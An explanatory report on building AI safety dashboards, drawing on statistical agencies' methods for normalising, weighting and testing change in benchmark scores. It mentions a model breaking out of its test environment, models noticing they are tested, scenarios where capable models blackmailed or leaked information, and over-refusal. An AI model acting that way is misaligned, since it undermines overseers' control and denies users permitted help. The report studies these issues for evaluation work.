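Among models trained for chat, this one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in results on the general tests. The researchers ranked the same models by this number and by their results on each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings, where 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse.

| Benchmark | What a high score should mean | Correlation with capability |
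|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Does not repeat common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups equally in decisions | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to defeat its safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
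| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general capability. That fraction depends heavily on what they counted as a safety benchmark. Their list included GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Researchers had used it in experiments on supervising very capable models, but most people would call it a capability test. The individual correlations are more informative than the fraction, and the negative ones are the most worrying because they mean stronger models did worse.

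A high correlation is not always a fault. A model that knows more probably repeats fewer myths, which benefits its users. But it is a mistake to credit the improvement to safety work, or to assume that the model has also improved in ways the test does not cover.

These results are dated, since they cover a few dozen models from 2024 and earlier. In the closest later test, *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. They found that the link to capability can depend on the scoring rule, even within one benchmark. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The average of a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a broad knowledge exam. For accuracy on safe records alone, the correlation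 was 0.16. That second correlation had been 0.85 when the researchers had tested only nine models, so a strong correlation in a small sample can disappear when more models are tested.

In a separate set of fictional scenarios where a model could use blackmail or leak information, more capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44. The later evidence therefore supports the 2024 paper's practical advice to measure each benchmark's link to capability instead of guessing it from the subject. It does not support a general claim that safety benchmarks just measure capability. Wang and colleagues measured capability with only two knowledge exams, and the models they tested are now at least a year old.

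They also found a plain defect in R-Judge. Its headline score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" labels that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). Suppose that a program labels everything unsafe. Its recall is 1, and its precision equals the share of records that really are unsafe, $\pi = 0.527$. So

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi} \approx 0.69$$

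Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than this, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some extent. Anyone choosing an indicator should work out the score of a program that always gives the same answer.

AgentHarm tests whether an agent will carry out harmful tasks. Its score falls with each step the agent completes and does not count refusals separately, so a model too weak to finish a task can look safe. This may partly explain why Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks. It was also the worst of the 18 at recognising safe behaviour in R-Judge.

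### Safety is more than one domain

If safety benchmarks disagree this much, a single domain called "safety" will not do. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, looked for the dimensions underneath. They ran eight safety benchmarks on 192 models and analysed the results as if the models were students sitting an exam. In their method, the probability that model $m$ gives the safe answer to question $j$ is

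$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta_m - b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_j$ describes how sharply the question separates abler models from less able ones. After estimating an ability for each model on each benchmark, they checked how many common factors could explain the pattern. One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Three explained 77%.

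They call the first factor refusal strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench also tended to refuse more on SORRY-Bench (a correlation of 0.89), and they tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether a model answers harmless requests that look harmful. A dashboard therefore needs only one of the first two, for the same reason that the UK dropped satisfaction with household income. But it should never show either without OR-Bench-Hard beside it, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. A rise in the refusal rate alone could be good or bad, which was also the problem with the UK's old disability measure.

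The other two factors are truthfulness, which was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, and contextual harm. The names of these two factors are less convincing. Do-Not-Answer is meant to test refusal of harmful requests, yet it grouped with TruthfulQA. The two benchmarks that define contextual harm, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only two of the eight scored by a program that searches for set phrases, so some of what they share could be the scoring method and not the behaviour. The evidence against a single safety score is strong, but a dashboard builder shouldn't treat these three factors as the definitive list of domains.

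The same method makes broad coverage cheaper. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten questions, each chosen based on the model's earlier answers, could recover the full score on several of the benchmarks. This cut the cost of running them by 97% to 99%, so cost is a poor reason to leave out a domain that already has a test.

### The OECD's scales of AI ability

The OECD, which has published well-being indicators since 2011, released a set of AI Capability Indicators in 2025. They cover nine kinds of human ability: language; social interaction; problem solving; creativity; metacognition and critical thinking; knowledge, learning and memory; vision; manipulation of objects; and robotic intelligence. Each has a five-level scale, where level 5 matches human performance across the whole ability. Experts placed the leading systems of late 2024 at level 2 or 3 on every scale, but those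 ratings are now badly out of date.

The approach is typical of a statistical body. The domains come first, and the levels describe in words what a system can do, so a new benchmark can replace an old one without changing the scale. A minister or a teacher can understand "level 3 in language" more easily than a score on a test they have never heard of. But the scales are too coarse to separate two models released a month apart. They also cover only what AI can do, not whether a model refuses dangerous requests or deceives its users. They could supply the capability half of a dashboard for education or employment policy, but most of the indicators for a release decision have to come from elsewhere.

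### A one-page sheet for a frontier model

The table below illustrates how the agencies' rules apply to a hypothetical new model, and is not a recommended standard. Its tiers are based on the UN's. A test is in Tier I if its method is public and people outside the developer have run it on a wide range of models. It is in Tier II if the method is clear but independent results are few or old, and in Tier III if there is no agreed method.

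| Domain | Candidate test | Tier | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert knowledge | Humanity's Last Exam | I | Exam questions are not work |
| Useful work | Epoch AI's tasks from its own staff | II | One employer, few kinds of task |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Long virology tasks and expert red teaming | II | Developers run most of it, and experts' ratings vary |
| Cyberattacks | Finding and exploiting software flaws | II | Each developer uses its own set of tests |
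| Refusal | HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard together | I | Long conversations and languages other than English |
| Harmful tasks as an agent | AgentHarm, with refusals reported separately | II | Independent results are for older models |
| Resistance to hijacking | AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection | II | Wang and colleagues could compare only five models |
| Honesty | Sycophancy test | II | Lies that have nothing to do with pleasing the user |
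| Behaviour without supervision | Developers' automated audits | III | A model may notice that it is being tested |
| Effects on users over months | None | III | Dependence, lost skills, mental health |

The *Benchmark Health Index* can help evaluators choose capability tests. Zhu and colleagues, some of whom work for the AI developer Alibaba, graded 158 benchmarks on how well they separate models, how much room for improvement they leave, and how many strong models have a reported score. Humanity's Last Exam ranked first, while GSM8K, a once-popular set of school mathematics problems, ranked 140th. The index does not check whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests, so a high grade is a reason to consider a test but not enough to justify choosing it.

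The refusal row should show the result for the worst category of harm as well as the average, for the same reason that the UK now counts people with low life satisfaction. A model that refuses 99% of harmful requests overall may refuse a much smaller share of those about one weapon. The sheet should also pair automated scores with people's judgements where possible, as the biology row already does and as the UK does with objective and subjective measures. A model's description of its own safety would be a poor substitute for either the scores or the judgements.

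Only two of the ten rows reach Tier I, compared with 20 of the UN's 31 indicators. The UN's rule for its first version would exclude the last two rows. They should stay on an AI dashboard because a reader deciding on a release would otherwise take a page of good results to mean that somebody had checked everything important. Funders and researchers can also see from an empty cell which test to build next.

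A dashboard should describe some things in words below the table. If a model broke out of its test environment, as Mythos 5.1 did, the reader needs to know what it did, how the evaluators found out and what the developer changed. Recording it only as "one incident" would leave out nearly all of that. The UN makes a similar point about torture, although most such AI incidents are far less grave.

### Who should be consulted

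Members of the public shaped the UK's domains, whereas developers mostly choose the domains in their own system cards. Benchmarks also come from a narrow group. Eriksson and colleagues cite research showing that a handful of elite institutions introduced the dominant datasets, and that many capability benchmarks originated in industry and centre on tasks with high economic reward. Another study they review found that most existing medical benchmarks did not meet clinicians' stated needs, and that there were no benchmarks for the tasks clinicians wanted most urgently.

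The public can help choose domains even though most people know little about virology or sandboxes. The UK asked people what mattered to them, then left statisticians and other experts to work out technical details such as how to survey labour underutilisation. In the same way, people can say whether they are more afraid of losing their job, being deceived by a chatbot or having an attack shut down their hospital without seeing any of the test questions, some of which have to stay secret.

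A public consultation should decide which domains to include, with extra effort to reach the people most likely to be harmed. Doctors, teachers, programmers and others who will work with the models should help choose tasks that resemble their jobs. Specialists in weapons and computer security have to design the tests of dangerous abilities, because hardly anyone else can judge them. Developers should advise on which tests are practical to run, but they should not be able to remove a domain because the results might be awkward.

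Time is a more serious obstacle, since the UK's review took about six months and developers release new models much more often. But a consultation on domains is not needed before every release. The UK has kept the same ten domains since its original debate and changed the measures inside them. A government or an independent institute could hold a similar debate for AI every few years, while evaluators replace individual tests as often as they need to. The public might well rank effects on users near the top of its list, and developers have the least reason to fill in that row before a launch.

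## Putting results on a common scale and telling change from noise

A dashboard for a frontier model mixes units. Benchmarks give percentages, biology experts rate a model's help from 0 to 4, and METR estimates the length of tasks a model can complete, measured in hours of human work. Such results have to be *normalised*, or converted to a common scale, before they can be combined. Comparing a new model with an old one also requires working out whether a difference is real, because the new model can score a point higher on a test without being any better.

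A dashboard that never adds up its indicators can often skip converting them to a common scale. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), which the OECD produced with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an index of firms' readiness for online business in which every indicator was already a percentage of firms, so converting them would only have hidden what they meant.

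### Five ways to normalise

The handbook uses average years of schooling in 23 countries to compare methods. The United States had the most, at 12 years, and Singapore and Slovenia had the least, at 7.1.

| Method | Formula | Finland (10 years) | Singapore (7.1 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max over the observed set | $\frac{x-\min}{\max-\min}$ | 0.59 | 0 |
| Fixed end points $a$ and $b$ | $\frac{x-a}{b-a}$ | 0.67 | 0.47 |
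| Standard score | $\frac{x-\text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$ | 0.26 | −1.58 |
| Rank | Position, counting from the lowest | 15th | Joint 1st |
| Distance from a threshold or other reference $r$ | $\frac{x-r}{r}$ | 0.04 | −0.26 |

The second row assumes end points of 0 and 15 years, and the reference in the last row is the 23-country average.

Min-max scaling gives the lowest result in a group a zero, so Singapore gets a zero for schooling even though people there have been to school. It also stretches small differences. If every model scores between 90% and 92% on a test, that two-point gap fills the whole scale from 0 to 1. Standard scores give extreme results a lot of influence. Outliers don't distort ranks, but ranks discard the size of every gap. Fixed end points preserve the sizes, but someone has to choose and justify the end points.

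Measuring distance from a threshold makes sense when the threshold is meaningful. The UK aims for inflation of 2%, and the ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK measures of National Well-being* (2026) treats deviations above and below that target as equally bad. It therefore counted a fall from 3.5% to 2.8% as an improvement. It counted the rise from 1.5% in 2021 to 2.8% in 2026 as no long-term change, since neither figure was far from the target. Scores on Anthropic's long virology tasks could similarly be reported as distances from its threshold of 0.80. Mythos 5.1's two scores were 0.01 and 0.07 above it.

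Indicators also have to point in the same direction, so that higher always means better. When the ONS charted greenhouse gas emissions with GDP and life satisfaction, it flipped the emissions line so that up meant fewer emissions. An AI dashboard needs the same adjustment, because a high score is good on a test of refusing harmful requests but bad on a test of virology.

A less obvious problem with dividing by the leader's score is that the result depends on where the scale puts zero. In the handbook's example, which combines temperature and humidity for two invented countries, one country's score rises very slightly from one year to the next if temperatures are in Celsius and falls very slightly if they are in Fahrenheit. AI results can have the same problem. If one model refuses 99% of harmful requests and another refuses 98%, the second looks 99% as good as the first, but if we count harmful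 answers instead, it is twice as bad. Counting harmful answers is more useful for a release decision, because those answers are what hurt people.

None of these formulas can correct a scale with uneven steps. METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated it for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

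### A third model can change the winner

Suppose that model P scores 80 and 40 on two tests, model Q scores 70 and 55, and the tests have equal weight. On a fixed scale from 0 to 100, Q leads by 62.5 to 60. Min-max needs a group of models to set the scale, so the result depends on who else is in the group:

| Scale | P | Q | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0 to 100 | 60 | 62.5 | Q |
| Min-max, with a third model at 60 and 0 | 0.86 | 0.75 | P |
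| Min-max, with a third model at 0 and 35 | 0.63 | 0.94 | Q |

P leads Q by 10 points on the first test, and Q leads P by 15 points on the second. Min-max scaling divides each lead by the range of scores on that test. If the third model scores 60 and 0, the ranges are 20 and 55, so P's lead becomes 10/20 = 0.50 and Q's becomes 15/55 = 0.27. If the third model scores 0 and 35, the ranges are 80 and 20, so P's lead falls to 0.13 and Q's rises to 0.75. Q's lead is now the larger one, even though P's and Q's scores haven't changed and the third model trails both of them on each test.

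Standard scores change the leader in the same way, with P ahead by 0.79 to 0.50 in the first group and Q ahead by 0.97 to 0.23 in the second. Ranks give a tie in both groups because P and Q each win one test. But adding a third model that scored 75 and 30 would put P ahead, because that model would rank between P and Q on the first test only.

*The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) applies min-max scaling to 42 indicators of how active 36 countries are in AI. The United States came first for 2023 with 70.06 points out of 100, and China second with 40.17. The United States also had the most private investment in AI. If it doubled that investment and nothing else changed, every other country's score on that indicator would fall by roughly half. This dependence on the leading country is tolerable in a ranking for a single year, but it could mislead someone who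 follows one country's score over time.

The solution is to keep the scale fixed. The handbook describes a version of min-max that keeps the minimum and maximum from a starting year, so later scores can go above 1, which is not a problem. The ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026) does something similar with standard scores, measuring each quarter's figure against the average for 2011 to 2019. Most AI tests already have a natural minimum and maximum, but zero is not always the right minimum, because a model that guesses on a multiple-choice test with four options scores about 25%.

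Fixed end points are better for a release decision. If the end points depend on the other models in the comparison, a new model can score as safer just because a competitor has released a worse one, and the new model's developer usually picks those other models.

### How the ONS decides that a measure has changed

Many of the UK's well-being measures come from surveys. Each survey reaches different people, so the figures would move a little even if nobody's life had changed. The ONS therefore publishes 95% confidence intervals where it can. If it repeated a survey many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true figure.

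The ONS compares each measure's latest figure with those from about one year and about five years earlier. Its dashboard counts a measure as changed only if the 95% intervals of the two figures being compared do not overlap. For measures without intervals, the ONS follows the data owner's advice or makes no assessment. In an edition from the time of its 2022–23 review, 15 of the 44 measures had improved, nine had deteriorated, seven had not changed, and the ONS could not assess the other 13.

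In its user guide, the ONS calls this "a conservative method" and warns that it can miss real changes. Suppose the share of people who feel lonely goes from 20% to 22%, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.6 points. The intervals run from 18.8% to 21.2% and from 20.8% to 23.2%, so they overlap and the ONS would report no change. The usual test looks at the difference itself. The Health and Safety Executive's *Sampling errors and confidence intervals* gives the formula for two independent estimates:

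$$SE_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}$$

The standard error of the change is 0.85 points, and the 95% interval runs from 0.3 to 3.7 points. The interval excludes zero, so the usual test detects a change.

With equal standard errors, the usual test needs a difference of $1.96 \times \sqrt{2} = 2.77$ standard errors. The ONS rule needs $2 \times 1.96 = 3.92$. If nothing has really changed, chance alone produces a difference that large about 0.56% of the time, compared with 5% for the usual test. For a dashboard of 60 unchanged measures,

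$$60 \times 0.05 = 3 \qquad\qquad 60 \times 0.0056 \approx 0.3$$

The usual test would therefore raise about three false alarms per edition, and the ONS rule would raise about one every three editions. But if a real change is large enough for the usual test to detect it 80% of the time, the ONS rule detects it only about half the time.

That is a sensible trade-off for a public bulletin, where a false headline about rising loneliness does some damage and a real rise will probably show up the following year. It would also suit a developer that wants to announce an improvement. But it is a poor rule for detecting when a new model is less safe, because a small test with wide intervals would nearly always show "no change". The ONS reported no significant change when the UK's unemployment rate rose from 4.5% to 5.0% in the year to early 2026, but that result doesn't show that unemployment stayed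 the same.

For safety tests, the burden of proof should instead be on showing that there has been no unacceptable decline. The evaluator should decide in advance how large a decline would be acceptable, then check that the confidence interval for the change rules out anything worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets its bounds in advance and also compares two samples from the same model, where any apparent change must be noise. Running a whole dashboard twice on one model would show how many false alarms to expect, which matters even more if each alarm can block a release.

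The choice of baseline can matter as much as the test. The share of people in the UK reporting low life satisfaction fell between late 2020 and late 2025, but the ONS warns that part of this improvement is recovery from the pandemic. Anthropic's alignment results for Mythos 5.1 were between those for Mythos 5 and Opus 5, so the model could accurately be called better or worse, depending on which of the two it was compared with.

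### Error bars on AI results

AI evaluators have been slower to adopt error bars than statistical agencies. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing models, complains that researchers have mostly treated a benchmark score as an exact measurement. If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions right, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A score of 65% has a 95% interval of about two points either way on a test with 2,500 questions, and about nine points either way on a test with 100. Gemini 4 Carbon's 2.5-point lead over Claude Fable 5.2 on business workflows would be very weak evidence of a real difference if the test had 100 tasks, but strong evidence if it had 10,000.

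This formula treats the questions as a sample from a larger set of similar ones, which is not always what the evaluator wants. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on all similar questions. Using 22 models and three benchmarks, NIST showed that two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second. Safety evaluators nearly always need the second, because users will ask questions that are not in the test.

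When two models answer the same questions, evaluators can measure the difference between them much more precisely by comparing their answers question by question. Suppose that model A gets 700 of 1,000 questions right and model B gets 680. If the results are treated as separate samples, the difference is 2 points, give or take 4, so A's lead could easily be luck. But if only one model is right on 60 of the questions, and A is right on 40 of those, the difference is 2 points, give or take 1.5. The margin is smaller because the models are both right or both wrong on the other 940 questions, so those questions add no noise to the comparison. The ONS can't match answers this way when two surveys question different people.

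Comparing many models raises the same problem as the 60 measures, because each pair of models is another chance to find a false difference, and six models make 15 pairs. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six open models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about which model ranks higher need both question-by-question comparison and a correction for the number of pairs. When *evalci* applied such a correction to a public comparison of models, a third of the gaps between neighbours in the ranking were no longer significant.

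### Repeated runs, judges, prompts and effort

A model can give different answers to the same question. *MARO* (2026), a paper about answering questions on Korean policy reports, cites studies which found that outputs vary even under settings meant to prevent this, that the variation can change which model ranks first, and that some reported gains on small benchmarks are no larger than the difference between two runs.

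Repeating the test helps, but only with this one kind of noise. In many safety tests another AI model judges the answers, and a different judge might have given a different score. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, splits the uncertainty of an average score into its sources. Leaving out prompts and repeated runs, the main terms are

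$$\text{Var}(\text{average}) \approx \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{judge}}}{M} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{question}\times\text{judge}}}{NM}$$

for $N$ questions and $M$ judges. More questions shrink the first and third terms but leave the second untouched. An evaluator who uses one judge and adds thousands of questions gets a very narrow error bar around a number that another judge might not have produced.

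Messing tested this on 141 answers from four models to prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. About 94% of the judgements were "safe", and the three judges disagreed mainly about the few borderline answers. But differences connected to the judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the average score, while the wording of the judges' instructions on its own accounted for less than 0.5%. In this test and another on political content, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the real uncertainty was two to three times as large as it seemed. Using three judges and three versions of the instructions cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A larger design cut it by only another 5% at 120 times the cost.

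On MMLU, by contrast, a broad knowledge exam that has an answer key and needs no judge, the choice of questions mattered most, and asking each question three times was mostly a waste of money. Evaluators therefore need a small pilot to find the sources of noise in their own test before they pay for the full version. Extra judges do not guarantee accuracy, since three judges can make the same mistake. Someone still has to check a sample of their verdicts against human ones.

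The wording of a test can matter more than it did in Messing's own examples. Messing cites one study in which formatting changes alone moved accuracy by 76 points, and another in which reordering the answer options moved models by up to eight places in an MMLU ranking. If nobody has a reason to prefer one wording, it makes sense to average results over several.

Effort is different because a developer or user chooses it. Claude Fable 5.1 got its best overall FrontierCode score at medium effort, and an average over all effort levels would describe a model nobody uses. For ordinary work, the dashboard should show the setting customers will get. For dangerous abilities, it should show the strongest setting evaluators could find, since an attacker would look for it too.

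### Scores near a ceiling

Error bars can mislead when a model passes almost every test. Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 300 test requests. The standard error formula gives zero, which suggests perfect certainty. But a model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of producing none in 300 requests. As a rule of thumb, zero failures in $n$ independent trials are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about $3/n$. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, an evaluator would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

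Capability tests run out of hard tasks, and the only real fix is to add new, harder ones. In early 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the model had nearly exhausted METR's tasks. METR had few very long tasks, and it had to guess how long a person would need for many of the longest. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that capabilities relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

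Estimates of how long people take are uncertain even for shorter tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for this uncertainty widens the intervals by 14%, and that counting people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore much more reliable than any single model's figure, but a rule that took effect at, say, 24 hours would depend on a single model's figure.

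### Scoring what nobody measured

Some cells on the dashboard will be empty. Fattorini and colleagues fill each gap with the median of the countries that have data. This is convenient for ranking countries, but on an AI dashboard it would let a developer that expected a bad result skip the test and receive a typical score.

According to the OECD handbook, estimating missing data from the other data may be reasonable if the gap is accidental, but the estimate will be biased if data are missing because of what they would have shown, as when rich households decline to report their incomes. No statistical test can reveal this. Gaps in a developer's published results could easily arise for the same reason.

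*Measuring What Matters: The AI Pluralism Index* (Mushkani, 2026) takes a more cautious approach. It scores AI producers on how much say affected people have in their systems. The evidence comes from public documents and is often incomplete. Of the two main scores, the "evidence" score counts unknown values as 0, while the "known-only" score leaves them out and averages the rest. Mushkani also reports an upper bound that counts every unknown as 1, and *coverage*, the share of indicators with a known value.

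Suppose that a developer publishes results for three of the five tests in a domain, with normalised scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7:

$$\text{evidence} = \frac{2.4}{5} = 0.48 \qquad \text{known-only} = \frac{2.4}{3} = 0.80 \qquad \text{upper bound} = \frac{4.4}{5} = 0.88$$

Coverage is 60%. A competitor that publishes all five results and averages 0.70 ranks lower on the known-only score but higher on the evidence score. Mushkani recommends the evidence score with a minimum level of coverage for purchasing and safety-critical uses, and the known-only score with the full range for research and tracking change.

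The evidence score is the right default for a release decision because it gives the developer a reason to run the test and publish the result. It can be unfair to a model that came out before a test existed, but that matters less when the decision is about a new model. However, the zero has to mean the worst result. On a test of virology knowledge, where a low raw score is reassuring, an evaluator who entered 0 for a missing result would record the model as harmless.

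## Setting weights

Putting results on a common scale leaves open how much each one should count. In an index that adds up weighted scores, the weights determine how much of a gain on one measure makes up for a loss on another. If safety has a weight of 0.6 and capability 0.4, a model can lose two points of safety, gain three points of capability and keep the same total. Anyone who publishes such an index has set this trade-off, even if they picked the weights because they looked about right.

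### Who decides what counts

The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP sorts weighting methods into two families. Data-driven methods calculate weights from patterns in the scores. Normative methods start from a view of what matters, which can come from the index's builder, experts, a public consultation or people's preferences. A 2013 survey by María Ana Lugo and Koen Decancq, an economist who advised the group, puts methods based on people's own valuations in a separate hybrid class because they combine data with a value judgement. The table below also includes weights that readers set for themselves and "benefit-of-the-doubt" weights, which favour whoever is being scored.

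| Method | Source of the weights | Who makes the value judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | Every domain or indicator counts the same | Whoever drew up the list |
| Data-driven | Statistical patterns in the scores | Nobody openly, but in effect whoever chose the indicators |
| Expert | A panel divides up points | The panel and whoever invited it |
| Preference-based | Surveys, choices or data on life satisfaction | The people studied, as researchers interpret them |
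| User-set | Each reader | The reader, within a list somebody else chose |
| Benefit of the doubt | The weights that give each unit its best score | In effect, the unit being scored |

Equal weights are the usual choice. The Human Development Index gives income, health and education the same weight. The UN group considers this easy to communicate but "essentially arbitrary", since nobody has shown that one normalised unit of health is worth one of education. The weight each topic gets also depends on how the builder divides up the subject. An AI index with domains for coding, mathematics, science and safety gives safety a quarter of the total weight. If the builder merges the first three into a single capability domain, safety gets half.

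The best-known data-driven method is principal component analysis, which Ren and colleagues used to give each model a single capability score. The method gives the largest weights to indicators that rise and fall together. This helps find a common factor, but an important indicator may well move independently of the others and so get little weight. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2013), in *Ratings and rankings*, add that such weights are hard to interpret and explain. They mention an index of product market regulation whose builders replaced the method with a simpler one.

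A common way to collect expert opinion is to give each expert 100 tokens to divide among the indicators. This makes the judgement visible, but the result depends on how the organisers word the question and whom they invite. Virologists and software buyers, for example, would probably divide their tokens between biosecurity and coding very differently.

Preference-based weights come from what people say they would trade, from what they choose, or from statistical links between the indicators and life satisfaction. If life satisfaction rises by 0.3 points with each unit of health and by 0.1 with each unit of air quality, health gets three times the weight of air quality. Preference-based weights make sense when the people whose preferences count also bear the consequences. An AI company's customers, for example, can say how much speed they would give up for accuracy. But most of the people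 a biological attack would harm are not customers, so weights based on customers' preferences would leave them out.

The OECD's Better Life Index lets users set the weights. It scores countries on eleven topics, including housing, income, health and work-life balance, and users rate the importance of each from 0 to 5. A topic's weight is its rating divided by the sum of all the ratings. Across OECD countries, users who shared their ratings have tended to rank health, education and life satisfaction above income, the topic closest to GDP. However, these ratings are weak evidence of what the public as a whole wants, because people who visit a website about well-being statistics and adjust the weights are not a representative sample.

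Epoch AI had a similar idea for AI models, saying in *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* that it planned to let users who disagreed with its choice of benchmarks define their own subset. An evaluator can get much of the same benefit by publishing the weight at which a ranking changes, so that readers can see whether their disagreement about weights affects the result. In the earlier example of models P (80 and 40) and Q (70 and 55), P leads only if the first test gets more than 60% of the weight.

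Benefit-of-the-doubt weights began as a way to compare countries' economic performance without deciding which goals each country should pursue. For each unit $o$, a computer searches for the weights that maximise its score, on the condition that no unit in the comparison would score above 1 with those same weights:

$$\text{score}_o = \max_{w \ge 0} \sum_i w_i x_{io} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i w_i x_{ij} \le 1 \text{ for every unit } j$$

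A low score is therefore hard to dispute, because the unit did badly even under the weights that suited it best. A high score is much weaker evidence of good performance. P and Q would both get a perfect 1, P by putting all its weight on the first test and Q by putting all its weight on the second. *The Token Efficiency Index* (Wong, Das and Dhami, 2026) used the method to score how efficiently 39 organisations spend money on AI. Seven got a perfect score, several of them by putting nearly all their weight on one of the three metrics. The method is badly suited to release decisions, because the developer of the best coding model could get full marks whatever the safety tests found.

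### Equal weights with unequal influence

The weights in an index's formula are its *nominal weights*. An indicator's influence on the result depends on its nominal weight, how much it varies, and how it correlates with the other indicators, though readers usually take the nominal weight as a measure of its importance.

Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the effect of variance with a university dean who rates staff on publications, teaching and administration, and wants all three to count equally. If the publication scores have seven times the variance of the other two, and the three scores are uncorrelated, publications share 78% of their variance with the overall rating. Teaching and administration share less than 2% each, so lecturers would soon work out that only publications matter.

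The dean can fix this by rescaling the three indicators to equal variance, but correlation causes the same trouble. Suppose that an AI evaluator has two capability tests and one safety test, all with equal variance and a weight of one third. The capability tests have a correlation of $\rho = 0.9$ with each other, and the safety test is uncorrelated with either. The share of variance that each test has in common with the index is its squared correlation with the index:

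$$R^2_{\text{capability}} = \frac{(1+\rho)^2}{3+2\rho} = \frac{3.61}{4.8} \approx 75\% \qquad R^2_{\text{safety}} = \frac{1}{3+2\rho} = \frac{1}{4.8} \approx 21\%$$

The denominator is the variance of the sum of the three scores. Each score contributes 1, and the correlation between the two capability tests adds $2\rho$. The shares add up to more than 100% because the two capability tests largely measure the same thing, so their overlap is counted twice.

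Psychometricians use a slightly different measure, the *effective weight*, which does add up to 100%. It is the covariance between an indicator's weighted score and the index, divided by the variance of the index. Here it is about 40% for each capability test and 21% for the safety test, even though the safety test was assigned a third of the weight.

The evaluator could change the weights in several ways:

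| Scheme | Nominal weights (capability, capability, safety) | Variance each capability test shares with the index | Variance the safety test shares with the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal by test | 33%, 33%, 33% | 75% | 21% |
| Equal by domain | 25%, 25%, 50% | 46% | 51% |
| Chosen to equalise the shares | 25.6%, 25.6%, 48.7% | 49% | 49% |
| Principal component analysis | 50%, 50%, 0% | 95% | 0% |

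Averaging the two capability tests and then giving each domain half the weight comes very close to equal influence and is easy to explain. Principal component analysis gives the safety test a weight of exactly zero because the weights come from the direction in which the scores vary most, and only the capability tests contribute to that direction. A data-driven method can therefore remove safety from an index without anybody deciding that safety is unimportant.

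The problem gets worse if more capable models do worse on the safety test. If the safety test's correlation with both capability tests is −0.5, the equally weighted index has no correlation with safety. Below −0.5, models with a higher index tend to be less safe. Ren and colleagues found correlations with capability below −0.5 for both sycophancy and biosecurity.

Real rankings have the same problem. Paruolo and colleagues examined six indices using the *main effect*, the proportion by which the variance of the index would fall on average if one indicator were held fixed. It equals the squared correlation between the indicator and the index when their relationship is a straight line, but it also works for curves. In the 2008 *Times Higher Education* university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a nominal weight of 20%, but its main effect was only 9% of the total across the six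 indicators. In Shanghai's ranking from the same year, two indicators had a nominal weight of 10% and four had 20%, but the main effects of all six were between 14% and 19% of the total.

Changing the nominal weights cannot always give indicators the importance that an index's builders want. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would produce the importance each index's builders had stated. In most cases, at least one weight would have had to be negative, so a university would have lost points for doing better on that indicator. When this happens, the builders have to change the indicators or stop claiming that importance for them.

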